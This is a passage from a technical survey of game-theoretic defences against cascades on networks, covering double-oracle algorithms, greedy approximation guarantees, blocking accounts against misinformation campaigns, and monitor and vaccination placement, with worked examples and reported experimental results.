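4. If neither response improves on what its player already gets, stop. Otherwise add the new responses to the lists and return to step 2.

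When the method stops, the oracles have searched every set and found nothing better, so the two mixed strategies are a Nash equilibrium of the full game, even if most sets never appeared on a list. The method must stop because the number of sets is finite and every round except the last adds at least one.

Each round also bounds the value of the game. The attacker's best response gives the most damage possible against the defender's current strategy, so the value cannot be higher. The defender's best response gives the least damage possible from the attacker's current strategy, so the value cannot be lower. If an approximate answer will do, the algorithm can stop when the two bounds are close enough.

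McMahan and colleagues solved one version of the robot problem in 18.3 seconds with the double-oracle method, which took 30 rounds. Solving the full linear program took 8,713 seconds, partly because it was using up the computer's memory.

### Solving the two stars by hand

The two-star game from the first section illustrates the method. In that game, protection blocks the attacker but does not spread. To keep the example short, suppose the defender can protect only the two hubs. The defender's list starts with "protect hub A" and the attacker's with "seed a leaf of A".

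In the first round, each player has only one option and the attacker infects 1 node. The defender has no better response, since protecting hub B instead would let the infection spread to all of star A. The attacker can do better by switching to star B, where any seed infects 5 nodes. Suppose its oracle returns a leaf of B.

In the second round, the attacker seeds the new leaf and infects 5 nodes. It cannot improve on this, but the defender can reduce the damage to 1 by protecting hub B, so that option joins the defender's list. In the third round, each player has two options. The attacker infects 1 node if it picks the star with the protected hub and 5 if it picks the other, so each player chooses between its options with equal probability, and the average is 3. The attacker cannot do better by switching, because seeding a hub would infect only 2.5 nodes on average and seeding any other leaf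 would infect 3. The defender cannot do better either, because protecting either hub leaves an average of 3 infected, so the method stops.

| Round | Defender's list | Attacker's list | Value of the small game | Lower and upper bound | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hub A | leaf of A | 1 | 1 and 5 | leaf of B |
| 2 | hub A | leaf of A, leaf of B | 5 | 1 and 5 | hub B |
| 3 | hub A, hub B | leaf of A, leaf of B | 3 | 3 and 3 | nothing |

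The small game's value rises from 1 to 5 and then falls to 3, so it is a poor guide to progress, and the bounds are more useful. The hub seeds never appear on the attacker's list, so nobody has to calculate their average damage in a larger table.

The method would need more rounds if the defender could also protect leaves. If the attacker chose with equal probability between one fixed leaf of A and one fixed leaf of B, the defender could protect one of those two leaves, which would stop the attack half the time and reduce the average to 2.5. The attacker would then have to spread its choice over at least two leaves in each star to bring the average back to 3.

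### How many rounds it can take

The number of rounds also depends on how the oracle breaks ties. In the first round above, hub B was as good a response as a leaf of B. If the oracle had returned the hub, the attacker would still have needed the leaf later, and the method would have taken four rounds instead of three.

In some games, the method is extremely slow. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, describe a game in which both players pick a number from 0 to $n-1$. The higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. Both players should pick the highest number, but if the largest number on the opponent's list is 7, the best response is at most 8, so the numbers on the lists rise in small steps. Zhang and Sandholm encode the numbers in binary, which lets a game with a number of states proportional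 to $k$ contain $2^k$ numbers. From a random start, the method needs on the order of $2^k$ rounds on average. For $k=20$, that is on the order of a million rounds to find an equilibrium in which each player uses one strategy.

These games are not cascades. Zhang and Sandholm note that the method usually needs only tens or hundreds of rounds in practice, even for games far too large to write out in full. But it is not guaranteed to finish quickly in general, and a user who has to stop early should rely on the bounds.

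### When the best response is only approximate

The double-oracle method avoids the huge table, but every round still requires two best responses, which are hard to find in the contest for leaders. In *Limiting the Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks*, Budak, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2011) proved that finding the defender's best response is NP-hard. An oracle that returns a good response, but not necessarily the best, is therefore a natural choice.

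The first guarantee for this came from *Multi-Step Multi-Sensor Hider-Seeker Games* (2009), in which Halvorson, Conitzer and Parr study a fugitive who moves across a grid while a seeker points several cameras. They compute the fugitive's best response exactly but choose the camera positions greedily, which achieves at least half the best possible chance of capture. They prove that the seeker's final mixed strategy then also achieves at least half of what optimal play would. Tsai and colleagues extended the result from one half to any fraction $\alpha$.

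Let $u(p,q)$ be the defender's expected payoff when the defender plays the mixed strategy $p$ and the attacker plays $q$. Suppose that payoffs are never negative and that the defender's oracle always returns a set $D'$ worth at least $\alpha$ times the best response. Let $p^*$ be an optimal strategy for the defender and $U^*$ the payoff it guarantees. When the method stops at $(p,q)$,

$$u(p,q)\ \ge\ u(D',q)\ \ge\ \alpha\,\max_D u(D,q)\ \ge\ \alpha\,u(p^*,q)\ \ge\ \alpha\,U^*.$$

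The first inequality holds because the method stops only when $D'$ does not improve on $p$. The second follows from the oracle's guarantee. The third holds because no mixed strategy can beat the best pure response, and the fourth because $p^*$ yields at least $U^*$ against any attack.

The chain compares payoffs only against $q$, the attacker's final strategy. If the attacker's oracle is exact, $q$ is a best response to $p$, so no other attack can push the defender's payoff below $u(p,q)$. The defender is then guaranteed at least $\alpha U^*$ whatever the attacker does.

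### Losses need recounting

In the hide-and-seek game, the payoff is a probability of capture, which is never negative. The theorem cannot be applied as stated to the contest for leaders, because the defender's payoff there is minus the number of leaders lost. If the best response loses 10 leaders, its payoff is −10, and a 63% oracle would need a payoff of at least 0.63 × (−10) = −6.3. It would have to lose fewer leaders than the best response, which is impossible.

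The remedy is to count the leaders the attacker does not win. In a network of $n$ leaders, this is

$$u(D,A) = n-\sigma(A\mid D).$$

It is never negative, and it changes neither player's best responses because it adds the same constant $n$ to every payoff. Counting the leaders that the defence saves, compared with having no defence, would not work because that number depends on how much damage the attack would have done. An attacker who tried to minimize it might choose an attack that hardly spreads.

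Greedy selection gives a value for the fraction $\alpha$ in the theorem. Budak and colleagues studied a true story that competes with a false one. As before, suppose the coin for every edge is flipped in advance. If both stories use the same coin flips and ties go to the true one, a node escapes the false story when some source of the true story is at least as close as the nearest source of the false one. Each defender source therefore saves a fixed set of nodes, as each vaccination did in the spreading-vaccine model. Returns diminish for the same reason, so choosing sources greedily saves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the maximum possible. Also counting the leaders the attacker would not have won anyway can only raise this fraction. If the attacker's oracle is exact, the theorem then applies with $\alpha = 1-1/e$, apart from simulation error.

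However, settling ties by coin toss can make the defender's second success worth more than the first. Suppose three neighbours reach an undecided leader in the same step, one on the defender's side and two on the attacker's. If the defender had won over one of the attacker's two, the result would still be a coin toss, but winning over both would secure the leader. In an eight-node network of this kind, where influence always spreads, adding a source saves 1.5 leaders on average if it comes before another source and 1.625 if it comes after. The proof of the greedy guarantee therefore does not cover the contest exactly as Tsai and colleagues define it, though the gap is probably small in practice. The proof does hold if ties go to the defender, and Budak and colleagues note that their algorithms also work if random delays rule out ties.

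The proof also works only if both sides are equally persuasive along each edge. Budak and colleagues show that diminishing returns can fail if one story spreads more easily than the other, except in special cases such as a true story that everybody passes on. An army of outsiders may well be less persuasive than local insurgents, or more persuasive.

### What 63% is worth

The guarantee can be too weak to be useful. Suppose the best defence limits the attacker to 40 of 100 leaders, keeping 60 from it. The theorem guarantees keeping at least 63% of that number, or about 38, so the attacker could still win 62. This guarantee doesn't help if the attacker would win only 50 with no defence.

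It also holds only if someone can compute the attacker's best response exactly, which in practice means trying every set of sources. If both oracles are greedy, the method may stop because it failed to find a damaging attack. In the example, the attacker's final strategy wins at most 62 leaders, but another attack could win up to 1/0.63 times as many, or about 98. Tsai and colleagues therefore claim no guarantee for this combination, but they argue that it is still worth using because each side keeps responding to the other.

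### Four oracles

Tsai and colleagues built four oracles and tried them in different combinations.

The exact oracle simulates the cascade from every possible set of sources against each of the opponent's current strategies. The approximate oracle chooses nodes greedily, using simulation to compare them.

The third, called LSMI (Local Shortest-paths for Multiple Influencers), is also greedy but replaces the simulations with a quick estimate. It assumes that a source influences a node only along one short path, and it ignores paths whose probability is below 0.001. With an edge probability of 0.3, it therefore looks at most five steps away. It goes through the sources from nearest to farthest, counting each only to the extent that closer ones have failed to influence the node.

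Suppose a defender source is one step from a leader and an attacker source is two steps away. The defender wins the leader with probability 0.3. The attacker can win only if the defender fails and the attacker's influence crosses two edges, so its probability is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.063. These estimates can be far off because they leave out other routes, but a greedy choice only requires the ranking of the nodes to be right.

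The oracle that needs the least computation uses PageRank, a method for ranking web pages that gives a node a high score if it is well connected to other high-scoring nodes. The attacker picks the highest-scoring nodes and ignores the defender. The defender picks the highest-scoring neighbours of the attacker's sources.

### Results on networks

The main tests used an edge probability of 0.3 and stopped any run that took longer than 20 minutes. The next table gives the approximate size of the largest randomly generated scale-free graphs that each combination could handle. In these graphs, a few nodes have many neighbours and most have few.

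| Defender's oracle | Attacker's oracle | Nodes | Sources per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full payoff table) | None (full payoff table) | 11–12 | 3 |
| Exact | Exact | 15 | 3 |
| Approximate | Exact | 20 | 3 |
| Approximate | Approximate | 100 | 3 |
| LSMI | LSMI | 450 | 20 |
| LSMI | PageRank | 700 | 20 |
| PageRank | PageRank | over 1,000 | 20 |

Only the third row combines a greedy defender with an exact attacker, as the 63% guarantee requires. That combination can handle only about 20 nodes, far fewer than the 73 leaders in one district. A faster defender oracle hardly helps, because the exact search for the attacker takes most of the time. For networks of realistic size, the evidence therefore has to come from experiments rather than from the guarantee.

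On Hung's Afghan network, the methods that finished in time did about equally well. The district has seven village areas and a central group of district leaders. Within each group, almost everyone influences everyone else. The PageRank defender mostly chose two well-connected district leaders and one ordinary member of the largest village. This worked because the attacker's best choice was often the best-connected district leader and someone in that same village, so the defender's sources were next to the attacker's. The LSMI defender more often chose the attacker's likely sources themselves, since a 50% chance of eliminating one was worth slightly more. The attackers also used a village leader far from the largest village, which suggests they gained from spacing out their sources as well as from choosing well-connected ones.

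The same pattern held when Tsai and colleagues joined several artificial districts of 70 leaders each. LSMI was very slightly better for the defender. Four combinations of the quick oracles could handle networks as large as those a battalion faces.

On scale-free graphs, the PageRank defender did noticeably worse. It considers only the immediate neighbours of the attacker's sources, which is a sensible shortcut in a village where everyone is connected but not in a sparse network. Using PageRank as the attacker's oracle did much less harm, and with an LSMI defender the results were close to the best. This combination also handled about 700 nodes instead of 450, because an attacker that ignores the defence soon stops producing new strategies.

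Tsai and colleagues also compared the four combinations of LSMI and PageRank with no defender, on scale-free graphs of 80, 160 and 240 nodes with 10 sources per side. All four reduced the number of nodes the attacker won by at least 30 to 40%, which improved the defender's reward by the same percentage because the reward is minus that number.

For networks of more than about 20 nodes, these scores come from a greedy attacker, because an exact one would take too long. A cleverer attacker could do more damage. Tsai and colleagues consider this very unlikely because the attacker's problem is NP-hard, but NP-hardness concerns the worst case and does not rule out better attacks on a particular network. Their tests on smaller graphs, where they could use an exact attacker, are more reassuring because most combinations scored about as well as the optimal methods.

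Randomizing mattered most when edge probabilities were low and influence spread poorly. The attacker's sources then account for most of the leaders it wins, so it can avoid the defender by moving to another part of the network. The LSMI defender responds by choosing among many more nodes. On larger scale-free graphs with a fixed number of sources, both players used fewer strategies because, as Tsai and colleagues explain, only a few sets of nodes are worth choosing.

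All these results come from testing algorithms on a model. The Afghan network was based on real data, but the edge probability of 0.3 was an assumption, and the scores come from the same simulated cascades that the model uses to define success. Nobody sent teams to villages according to these strategies or measured whether a visit to one leader changed the opinions of others. The basic model also assumes that both sides know the whole network. *Bayesian security games for controlling contagion* (Tsai, Qian and colleagues, 2013) drops that assumption.

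### Monitoring an outbreak that tries to stay hidden

Tang (2018), in *Towards Robust Monitoring of Stealthy Diffusion*, applied the double-oracle method to a defender who wants to detect a cascade early. The defender chooses $k$ nodes as monitors, which raise the alarm when the infection reaches them. The attacker chooses a limited number of seeds and can also change the spread probabilities on a limited number of edges, each within a given range. For example, someone spreading a computer worm might send phishing emails that promise people a reward for forwarding an infected file.

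The attacker wins if the outbreak reaches $\alpha$ nodes and no monitor detects it before it reaches $\beta$ nodes. (Here $\alpha$ is a number of nodes, not the fraction in the theorem.) Usually $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, since the defender needs time to react. More seeds help the outbreak grow but make early detection more likely. An attacker who needs only a single infection should therefore use one seed and make the infection spread less easily.

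The approximation theorem applies to this game. The defender's payoff is the probability of winning, so it is never negative. Monitors have diminishing returns because, for any given outcome of the coin flips, an extra monitor helps only if none of the others would have detected the outbreak in time. Greedy selection therefore achieves at least 63% of the best response's payoff.

The attacker can set a spread probability to any value in its range. But if all other probabilities are fixed, the defender's chance of winning changes linearly with the probability on one edge, so the attacker always has a best response that sets each probability to one end of its range. This leaves a finite number of attacks. If the attacker can choose only a few seeds and edges, an exact oracle can try every attack, and the final monitoring strategy achieves at least 63% of the optimum.

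Tang tested the method on a snapshot of Gnutella, a file-sharing network, with 8,114 computers and 26,013 connections. The defender had 60 to 100 monitors. It won more often when it had more monitors, when it could tolerate a larger outbreak before detection, and when the attacker needed to infect more computers. The attacker could choose up to 30 seeds and change up to 50 edges. There are about $10^{85}$ ways to choose 30 seeds, even before changing any edges. No oracle can try them all, so the 63% guarantee does not extend to this experiment.

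## Blocking accounts before a misinformation campaign chooses its seeds

In the contest for local leaders, each side could hide its next move. A social media platform that suspends accounts before an election usually cannot, because anyone can see which accounts have disappeared. The organizers of a misinformation campaign can study the remaining network before choosing their seeds. A mixed strategy therefore doesn't help the platform, which needs to find the single set of accounts whose removal minimizes the damage from the attacker's best response.

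Suppose a network has two groups of five people, and everyone in a group knows everyone else in it. An eleventh person, the bridge, knows two members of each group. Misinformation always spreads between people who know each other. The defender can remove one person before the attacker chooses one seed. The four people who know the bridge have five neighbours each, more than anyone else. Removing one of them doesn't separate the groups, because the bridge still knows another member of the same group, so the attacker can reach all ten remaining people. The bridge has only four neighbours, but removing it limits the attacker to five people.

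Here the defender can simply try all 11 removals. With 1,000 accounts and 20 removals there are about $10^{41}$ possibilities, and evaluating even one of them means solving the attacker's NP-hard seeding problem. (The next section gives the exact complexity class of the whole problem.)

### Counting only the first step

Jia and colleagues make the problem manageable by changing what the attacker maximizes. Instead of the expected spread, they count the nodes that are at most one step from a seed. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the defender blocks node $i$ and 0 otherwise, let $y_i$ be 1 if the attacker seeds it, and let $N[i]$ be node $i$ together with its neighbours. The bilevel program is

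$$\min_{x}\ \max_{y}\ \sum_i (1-x_i)\,\min\Big\{1,\sum_{j\in N[i]} y_j\Big\} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i\le k_D,\quad \sum_i y_i\le k_A,\quad y_i\le 1-x_i.$$

An unblocked node adds 1 to the sum if it is a seed or has a seed next to it. The inner minimum prevents the program from counting a node more than once when it has several seeds next to it.

The attacker's problem is still NP-hard, but solving it no longer requires simulating cascades. It is now an integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, and commercial solvers often handle these well. Jia and colleagues rely on experiments, rather than a proof, to justify using one-step reach as an approximation of the true spread.

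### Adding attacks one at a time

Constraint generation solves this program exactly. It resembles the double-oracle method, except that only the attacker has a list of strategies and the defender always plays a single set. In each round, the defender finds the blocks that minimize the damage from the worst attack on the list. That damage is a lower bound on the optimum, because the real attacker has more options than the list contains. The attacker then finds the best attack against those blocks. The damage from this attack is an upper bound, because the defender can limit the damage to that amount by using the same blocks. The new attack is added to the list, and the method stops when the bounds meet.

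In the example with two groups, suppose the list starts with an attack that seeds someone in group A who knows the bridge and reaches 6 people. Blocking that person reduces the damage to 0, so the lower bound is 0. The attacker responds by seeding someone in group B who knows the bridge, which again reaches 6. The best block against both attacks is the bridge, which limits each to 5 people. No other attack does better against this block, so both bounds are now 5. The method finds the answer with only two of the 11 possible attacks on its list.

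On larger networks the lists grow long, and each new attack adds variables and constraints for every node it reaches. Jia and colleagues ran the method on random graphs of 15 to 65 nodes, with five blocks and five seeds. Even when they let it stop once the bounds were within 3 nodes of each other, it took considerably longer than the approximation described next.

### Turning two problems into one

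The approximation lets the attacker use fractions of a seed, provided that they add up to at most $k_A$. The attacker's problem is then an ordinary linear program. Every linear program that maximizes something has a partner, called its dual, that minimizes something else and has the same optimal value. Replacing the attacker's program with its dual leaves two minimizations, and a solver can carry out both at once. Without one redundant set of variables, the result is

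$$\min\ k_A\lambda+\sum_i\big[(1-x_i)\,q_i+\gamma_i\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lambda+q_i\ \ge \sum_{j\in N[i]}\alpha_j, \qquad \alpha_i+\gamma_i\ \ge\ 1-x_i, \qquad \sum_i x_i\le k_D,$$

where each $x_i$ is 0 or 1 and the other variables are at least 0.

The new variables give an upper bound on the damage from any attack. Each unblocked node $i$ contributes 1, split between $\alpha_i$ and $\gamma_i$. A seed at node $i$ has the value $\lambda + q_i$, where $\lambda$ is the same for every seed and $q_i$ depends on the node. By the first constraint, this value must be at least the sum of $\alpha$ over the nodes the seed reaches. The program's objective is therefore at least the damage from any attack, and the program chooses the blocks and variable values that minimize it. In the example, the defender blocks the bridge and sets $\alpha_i=1$ for every other node. Then $\lambda=5$ and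 every $q_i=0$, which gives a bound of 5, equal to the damage.

The remaining obstacle is that $(1-x_i)q_i$ is a product of two variables. Jia and colleagues replace this product with a new variable and add linear constraints that force the new variable to equal $q_i$ if node $i$ is unblocked and 0 if it is blocked.

An attacker with fractional seeds can do at least as well as a real one, so the program may overestimate the attacker's reach but never underestimates it. In tests with 10 to 60 seeds on two real networks, fractional seeds raised the attacker's one-step reach by at most 0.26%. The networks were Hamsterster, a friendship network of 1,858 users of a website, and Email-Eu-core, which records emails among 1,005 people at a European research institution. On the small random graphs, the program's defences were close to the exact optimum.

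### What pruning costs

Even the single-level program is too slow for networks of this size, so Jia and colleagues shrink it by letting the defender block only nodes on a list of the best-connected ones. If the program leaves part of the budget unused, they use the rest to block the best-connected nodes that remain.

The table gives their results on Hamsterster with 400 blocks and 30 seeds. The cascade figures come from a greedy attacker and a spread probability of 0.4 per edge.

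| Nodes the defender may block | Time (seconds) | Spread of the cascade | One-step reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 7 | 189 | 210 |
| 500 | 13 | 154 | 194 |
| 550 | 17 | 147 | 175 |
| 600 | 131 | 138 | 164 |
| 639 | 589 | 133 | 155 |

In the first row, the defender has 400 blocks for 400 candidates, so there is nothing to optimize and the method blocks the 400 best-connected users. The drop from 189 to 133 is therefore the gain over that simple rule, about 29%. The method achieves three quarters of this gain in only 17 seconds. Beyond a certain number of candidates, the solver could not finish in a reasonable time.

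The budget of 400 blocks in this test is generous, since it removes more than a fifth of the users. The greedy attacker may also miss the most damaging seeds, so the true worst case could be higher than the table shows. In the other tests on real networks, the pruned program generally did better than blocking by number of neighbours. Simple rules did about as well as the full program on small artificial networks with a few dominant hubs, where the important nodes are easy to spot.

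### When one step is not enough

The last two columns of the table support the one-step proxy. As the defender gained more options, one-step reach fell by 26% and the actual spread by 29%. The proxy even overestimated the damage, because it counts every neighbour of a seed as reached, while each attempt in the real cascade succeeds only 40% of the time. With so many well-connected users blocked, the cascades probably had few routes left to spread further.

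The proxy can fail even on a simple network. Suppose a network consists of a star with six leaves and a separate chain of 21 nodes, and the defender can block one node before the attacker seeds one. One-step reach is 7 at the hub of the star and at most 3 on the chain, so a defender using the proxy blocks the hub. If spread is certain, the attacker then infects all 21 nodes of the chain. Blocking the middle of the chain would have limited the damage to 10 nodes.

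In this network, blocking the hub is the right choice when the probability of spreading along each edge is below about 0.67, because most cascades on the chain then die out early. One-step reach is therefore a reasonable guide when cascades typically end after a step or two, but not when a story can travel far through people with few contacts.

Bai, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Stackelberg Security Games with Contagious Attacks on a Network*, show how much damage an attack can do beyond its first step. In their model, an attack on one node hits every node within $k$ steps, and the defender distributes a limited resource, such as masks or medical staff, to reduce the losses. They computed the best defence for $k=1$ and $k=2$. When the defender had 10% or 20% of the resources needed to protect everyone, the second step raised the loss by a factor of 6 to 25 on most networks. For example,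 the loss rose from 43 to 484 on a random graph of 200 nodes. An exception was a network of US air routes, where most places were already within one step of the worst starting point.

Given these figures, a platform shouldn't use one-step reach to predict how many people a campaign will reach. The proxy could still select the right nodes to block, because a defence can be good against both short and long cascades, but the platform should test the recommended blocks against simulated cascades before relying on them.

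### Sampling whole cascades

Tanınmış, Aras and Altınel (2020), in *Improved x-space Algorithm for Min-Max Bilevel Problems*, keep the full cascade and use the linear threshold model. As the first section explained, that model is equivalent to letting each node keep at most one incoming edge at random and then counting the nodes that the seeds can reach. Tanınmış and colleagues draw a set $R$ of such random networks, called scenarios, before the optimization begins. They then solve

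$$\min_{|D|\le k_D}\ \max_{|A|\le k_A,\ A\cap D=\varnothing}\ \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\sigma_r(A\mid D),$$

where $\sigma_r(A\mid D)$ is the number of nodes that the seeds $A$ can reach in scenario $r$ without passing through a protected node. This technique is called sample average approximation. It replaces an expected value that nobody can compute exactly with an average over a fixed sample, which turns a random problem into a large deterministic one.

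To solve it, they improve the x-space algorithm, which Tang, Richard and Smith introduced in 2016. The improved version uses earlier attacks to rule out defences. If an attack caused damage $z$ against an earlier defence, it causes at least $z$ against any new defence that protects none of the nodes it infected in any scenario. For every attack found so far, a defence that improves on the best result so far must therefore protect at least one node that the attack infected.

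The algorithm searches for such a defence, first with a quick greedy method and then, if that fails, with an exact one. If it finds one, it computes the attacker's best response and adds that response to the list. If no such defence exists, the best one found so far is optimal.

In the example of two groups joined by a bridge, suppose the algorithm first protects the bridge and the attacker responds by infecting the 5 members of group A. A better defence would have to protect someone in that group. The algorithm tries each of the five in turn, and each time the attack infects all 10 other people. After trying 6 of the 11 defences, it has shown that protecting the bridge must be optimal, because no single person is on all six lists of infected people. The algorithm can need many rounds because it sets aside an old attack as soon as a defence protects one of its victims, even if the attack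 would still infect almost everyone else.

Tanınmış and colleagues tested the algorithm on 200 artificial problems with 20 to 40 nodes and up to 50 scenarios. The improved version solved 39 of the 40 problems with 40 nodes within an hour and the last within three hours, while the original solved only 9 in the first hour. At 25 nodes and 50 scenarios, the improvements cut the average time from 77 minutes to 40 seconds. With 40 nodes, the improved version's average time rose from about 1 minute with a single scenario to 20 minutes with 10, but only to 24 minutes with 50.

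A network of 40 nodes is still tiny, and the solution is exact only for the 50 sampled scenarios. That is a small sample compared with the 10,000 simulations Kempe and colleagues used for each seed set. A defence that is optimal for 50 scenarios may perform well on them partly by chance, so it needs testing on new ones.

### Why the defender cannot be greedy

*Strategic Monitor Placement against Malicious Flows*, by Auletta, De Nittis and colleagues, shows why greedy selection can fail for the defender, although it works well for the attacker. The defender places monitors, which stop a cascade from passing through a node. Seeds still have diminishing returns once the monitors are in place, so a greedy attacker is still guaranteed about 63% of the best possible result. Additional monitors need not have diminishing returns, even when the defender knows where the attack will start, so the same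 guarantee does not extend to placing them greedily.

In one example, a source has three neighbours, all connected to a fourth node behind them. If the defender places monitors on the neighbours one at a time, the first two each save only the node they are on. The third also saves the fourth node, so returns increase. In another example, a monitor saves two nodes if the defender adds it early but none if other monitors have already cut off the area, so returns diminish. The defender's objective is therefore neither submodular nor supermodular (having increasing returns throughout), and the standard guarantees for both kinds of function do not apply.

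The same thing happens in the network with two groups if it has a second bridge, who knows two other members of each group. The network now has 12 people, and the defender can remove two. Removing any one person leaves the other 11 connected, so a greedy defender has no reason to begin with a bridge. If it begins with anyone else, 10 people will be exposed after its second removal, whereas removing both bridges would have exposed only 5.

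Auletta and colleagues also give the defender a set of critical nodes that must never become infected. For example, a platform might want to protect teenagers from dangerous online challenges and, secondarily, limit the overall spread. The game is then no longer zero-sum. In one small network, moving a monitor saves the critical node but lets the attacker infect more people elsewhere, so both sides prefer the change.

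Their exact method goes through the sets of monitors that would separate the critical nodes from part of the network, and there can be exponentially many of these sets. A faster version spends part of the budget on defending the whole network and the rest on cutting off the critical nodes from the attacker's likely seeds. It also ignores any path that the infection would travel with a probability of 0.07 or less. This version handled artificial networks of 10,000 nodes within 25 hours, and the attacker never reached a critical node. Auletta and colleagues report that its results were within 10% of the optimum, but they could check this only on much smaller networks, because the faster version handles networks at least 30 times as large as the exact method can.

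### When protection needs a minimum amount

So far, one unit of budget has always protected one node. In Bai and colleagues' model, each node has its own requirement, and a defender who supplies less than this might as well have supplied nothing. A city of 3 million people might need 3 million masks, for example. A node that meets its requirement suffers no loss, but it does not stop the attack from reaching others. (The defender can also move some resources between neighbours once the attack has begun.)

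Bai and colleagues illustrate the model with 10 million masks and a map of North American cities. If an outbreak stays in one city, the best plan supplies the largest cities. If it also reaches neighbouring cities, this plan leaves a large loss around Chicago. The best plan then supplies Toronto, Chicago, Houston, San Diego and Miami. Under that plan, the worst outbreak starts in New York and affects 8.4 million people.

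Finding the best allocation is NP-hard even if every node has the same requirement and resources cannot move. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a loss below twice the minimum achievable with the same resources. Bai and colleagues instead compare their algorithm with the best plan that uses half the resources, and guarantee a loss at most twice that plan's.

The algorithm first solves a linear program that has half the resources and allows nodes to be partially protected. It then doubles every allocation, which fully protects every node that was at least half protected. The other nodes count as lost, but the linear program's loss already included more than half of their value, so the total loss at most doubles. This argument depends on the extra resources. If a node needs 1 unit and the defender has only 0.99, the loss in the linear program is 1% of the node's value,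 but the defender loses the whole node.

In the experiments, a refined version of the algorithm came close to the optimum on most networks. It was often more than ten times faster than the exact method when attacks spread two steps.

### Interventions that may fail

Users may ignore a warning that a platform attaches to a post. *Stochastic bilevel interdiction for fake news control in online social networks* (Moug and Shen, 2025) gives each such intervention a probability of success. The platform can suspend malicious accounts, which always works, or intervene on the link between two users, which may fail. Users may also disbelieve a story on their own. The platform aims to minimize the expected number of vulnerable users the story reaches.

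Moug and Shen assume that the platform already knows the malicious accounts, so nobody chooses new seeds in response to the defence. For each random outcome, they calculate the number of vulnerable users reached as a maximum flow. The flow enters at the malicious accounts, and each vulnerable user can pass at most one unit to a common sink. Maximum flow is a linear program, so its dual again turns the nested problem into a single minimization, this time without any loss of accuracy.

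A simple chain shows when a platform should wait before intervening. A malicious account is linked to one user, who is linked to a second, and the platform can intervene on only one of the two links. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the chances that an intervention on the first or second link succeeds, and let $q$ be the chance that the second user would otherwise believe the story. Intervening on the second link is at least as good if and only if

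$$p_2\ \ge\ \Big(1+\frac{1}{q}\Big)p_1.$$

Since $q$ is at most 1, the later intervention has to be at least twice as likely to succeed as the earlier one, which can protect both users. If the second user believes the story only half the time, the later intervention must be three times as likely to succeed, because there is less to prevent on that link.

For a larger test, Moug and Shen built a network of 23,505 actors from the film database IMDb, linking two actors if they had worked on the same project. They grouped the actors into 189 communities and assumed that a story spreads to everyone in a community once it reaches one member. The platform could intervene only on links between communities.

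To guard against lucky samples in their sample average approximation, they drew five separate samples of 100 scenarios and found the best plan for each. They compared these five plans on 1,000 new scenarios, picked the best one, and estimated its performance on another 1,000, so that the plan was not scored on the scenarios used to choose it. The estimated distance from the true optimum was at most 2.5%.

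The reliability of the interventions mattered more than their number. When users disbelieved the story half the time and interventions always worked, raising the budget from 100 links to 1,500 reduced the number of vulnerable users reached from about 12,100 to 3,700. When interventions instead failed half the time, the same increase reduced it only from about 13,900 to 13,300.

The best plan placed reliable interventions on a few central connections between large communities. If interventions could fail and users always believed the story, the best plan instead spread them over many connections between small communities.

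These results depend on the community model's assumption that an intervention between two communities either works on all the links between them or fails on all of them. When Moug and Shen let the intervention succeed or fail independently on each link, the number of users reached differed from the model's prediction by up to 37%. If failures are independent and many links join two communities, at least one link is likely to stay open.

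### What randomizing buys

As in the two-star game, a fixed defence can be wasteful when the attacker has many equally good targets. Suppose ten accounts have 1,000 followers each, with no overlap. A campaign can take over one account, and the platform can closely monitor six. If the platform always monitors the same six, the campaign takes over one of the other four and reaches 1,000 people. If the platform chooses six at random and keeps the choice secret, each account has a 60% chance of being monitored, and the campaign reaches 400 people on average. Random selection requires a measure that outsiders cannot see, so it suits monitoring better than suspensions.

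Wang and Wang, in their paper of May 2026, give an efficient way to find such a random plan when the attacker has several targets and only direct contacts count. An edge counts as damage if the attacker targets at least one of its ends and the defender has left that end unprotected. If the attacker targets both ends, the damage depends on how often the defender protects both at once. Wang and Wang avoid this complication by counting the edge separately for each end. Let $d_v$ be the number of edges at node $v$ and let $q_v$ be the probability that the defender protects it. The attacker's payoff from targeting a set $A$ then becomes

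$$\sum_{v\in A} d_v\,(1-q_v).$$

The formula never understates the damage, and it overstates it by at most a factor of two because an edge has only two ends. It doubles the damage from an edge if the defender protects both ends half the time and neither end otherwise. The edge then causes damage with probability one half, but the formula counts one half for each end, for a total of one.

With this payoff, the attacker picks the nodes with the highest values of $d_v(1-q_v)$, and the defender can find the best probabilities with a linear program. Wang and Wang convert these probabilities into a random choice among at most $n+1$ sets of nodes, where $n$ is the size of the network. The method also works with more complicated budgets, such as a separate limit for each region. They found another approximation of the attacker's payoff that is accurate to within a factor of 4/3. However, it depends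 on how often the defender protects each pair of nodes together, and they know of no efficient way to optimize it in general.

The computed plan is guaranteed to allow at most twice the damage of the best random plan. If the best random plan reduces the damage by less than half compared with the best fixed plan, the computed plan isn't guaranteed to beat the fixed one. It does beat the fixed one in the example with ten accounts, because the campaign has only one target and the formula is then exact.

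Extending the method to full cascades would require a different idea. As the first section showed, how far a cascade spreads depends on more than each node's chance of being protected. No formula based only on these chances can estimate the damage to within a fixed factor. Suppose a story must pass through ten accounts in a row to reach a large community that the attacker cannot seed directly. If the defender always protects exactly one of the ten, chosen at random, the story never gets through. If the defender instead protects all ten 10% of the time and none otherwise, each account still has a 10% chance of protection, but the story gets through 90% of the time.

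## Vaccinating before an attack and protecting after it

Many defenders can act both before and after an attack, unlike a platform that only suspends accounts in advance or a firefighter who only responds afterwards. A company can patch some of its computers today and disconnect others once malware appears. *Multilevel Approaches for the Critical Node Problem* (Baggio, Carvalho and colleagues, 2021) combines both kinds of defence in a three-move game called the multilevel critical node problem.

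The defender first vaccinates up to $k_V$ nodes. The attacker sees which ones and seeds up to $k_A$ of the others. The defender then sees the seeds and protects up to $k_P$ further nodes. The infection then spreads with certainty across every edge, except to vaccinated or protected nodes. Vaccinated and protected nodes count as saved, and the defender wants to save as many nodes as possible.

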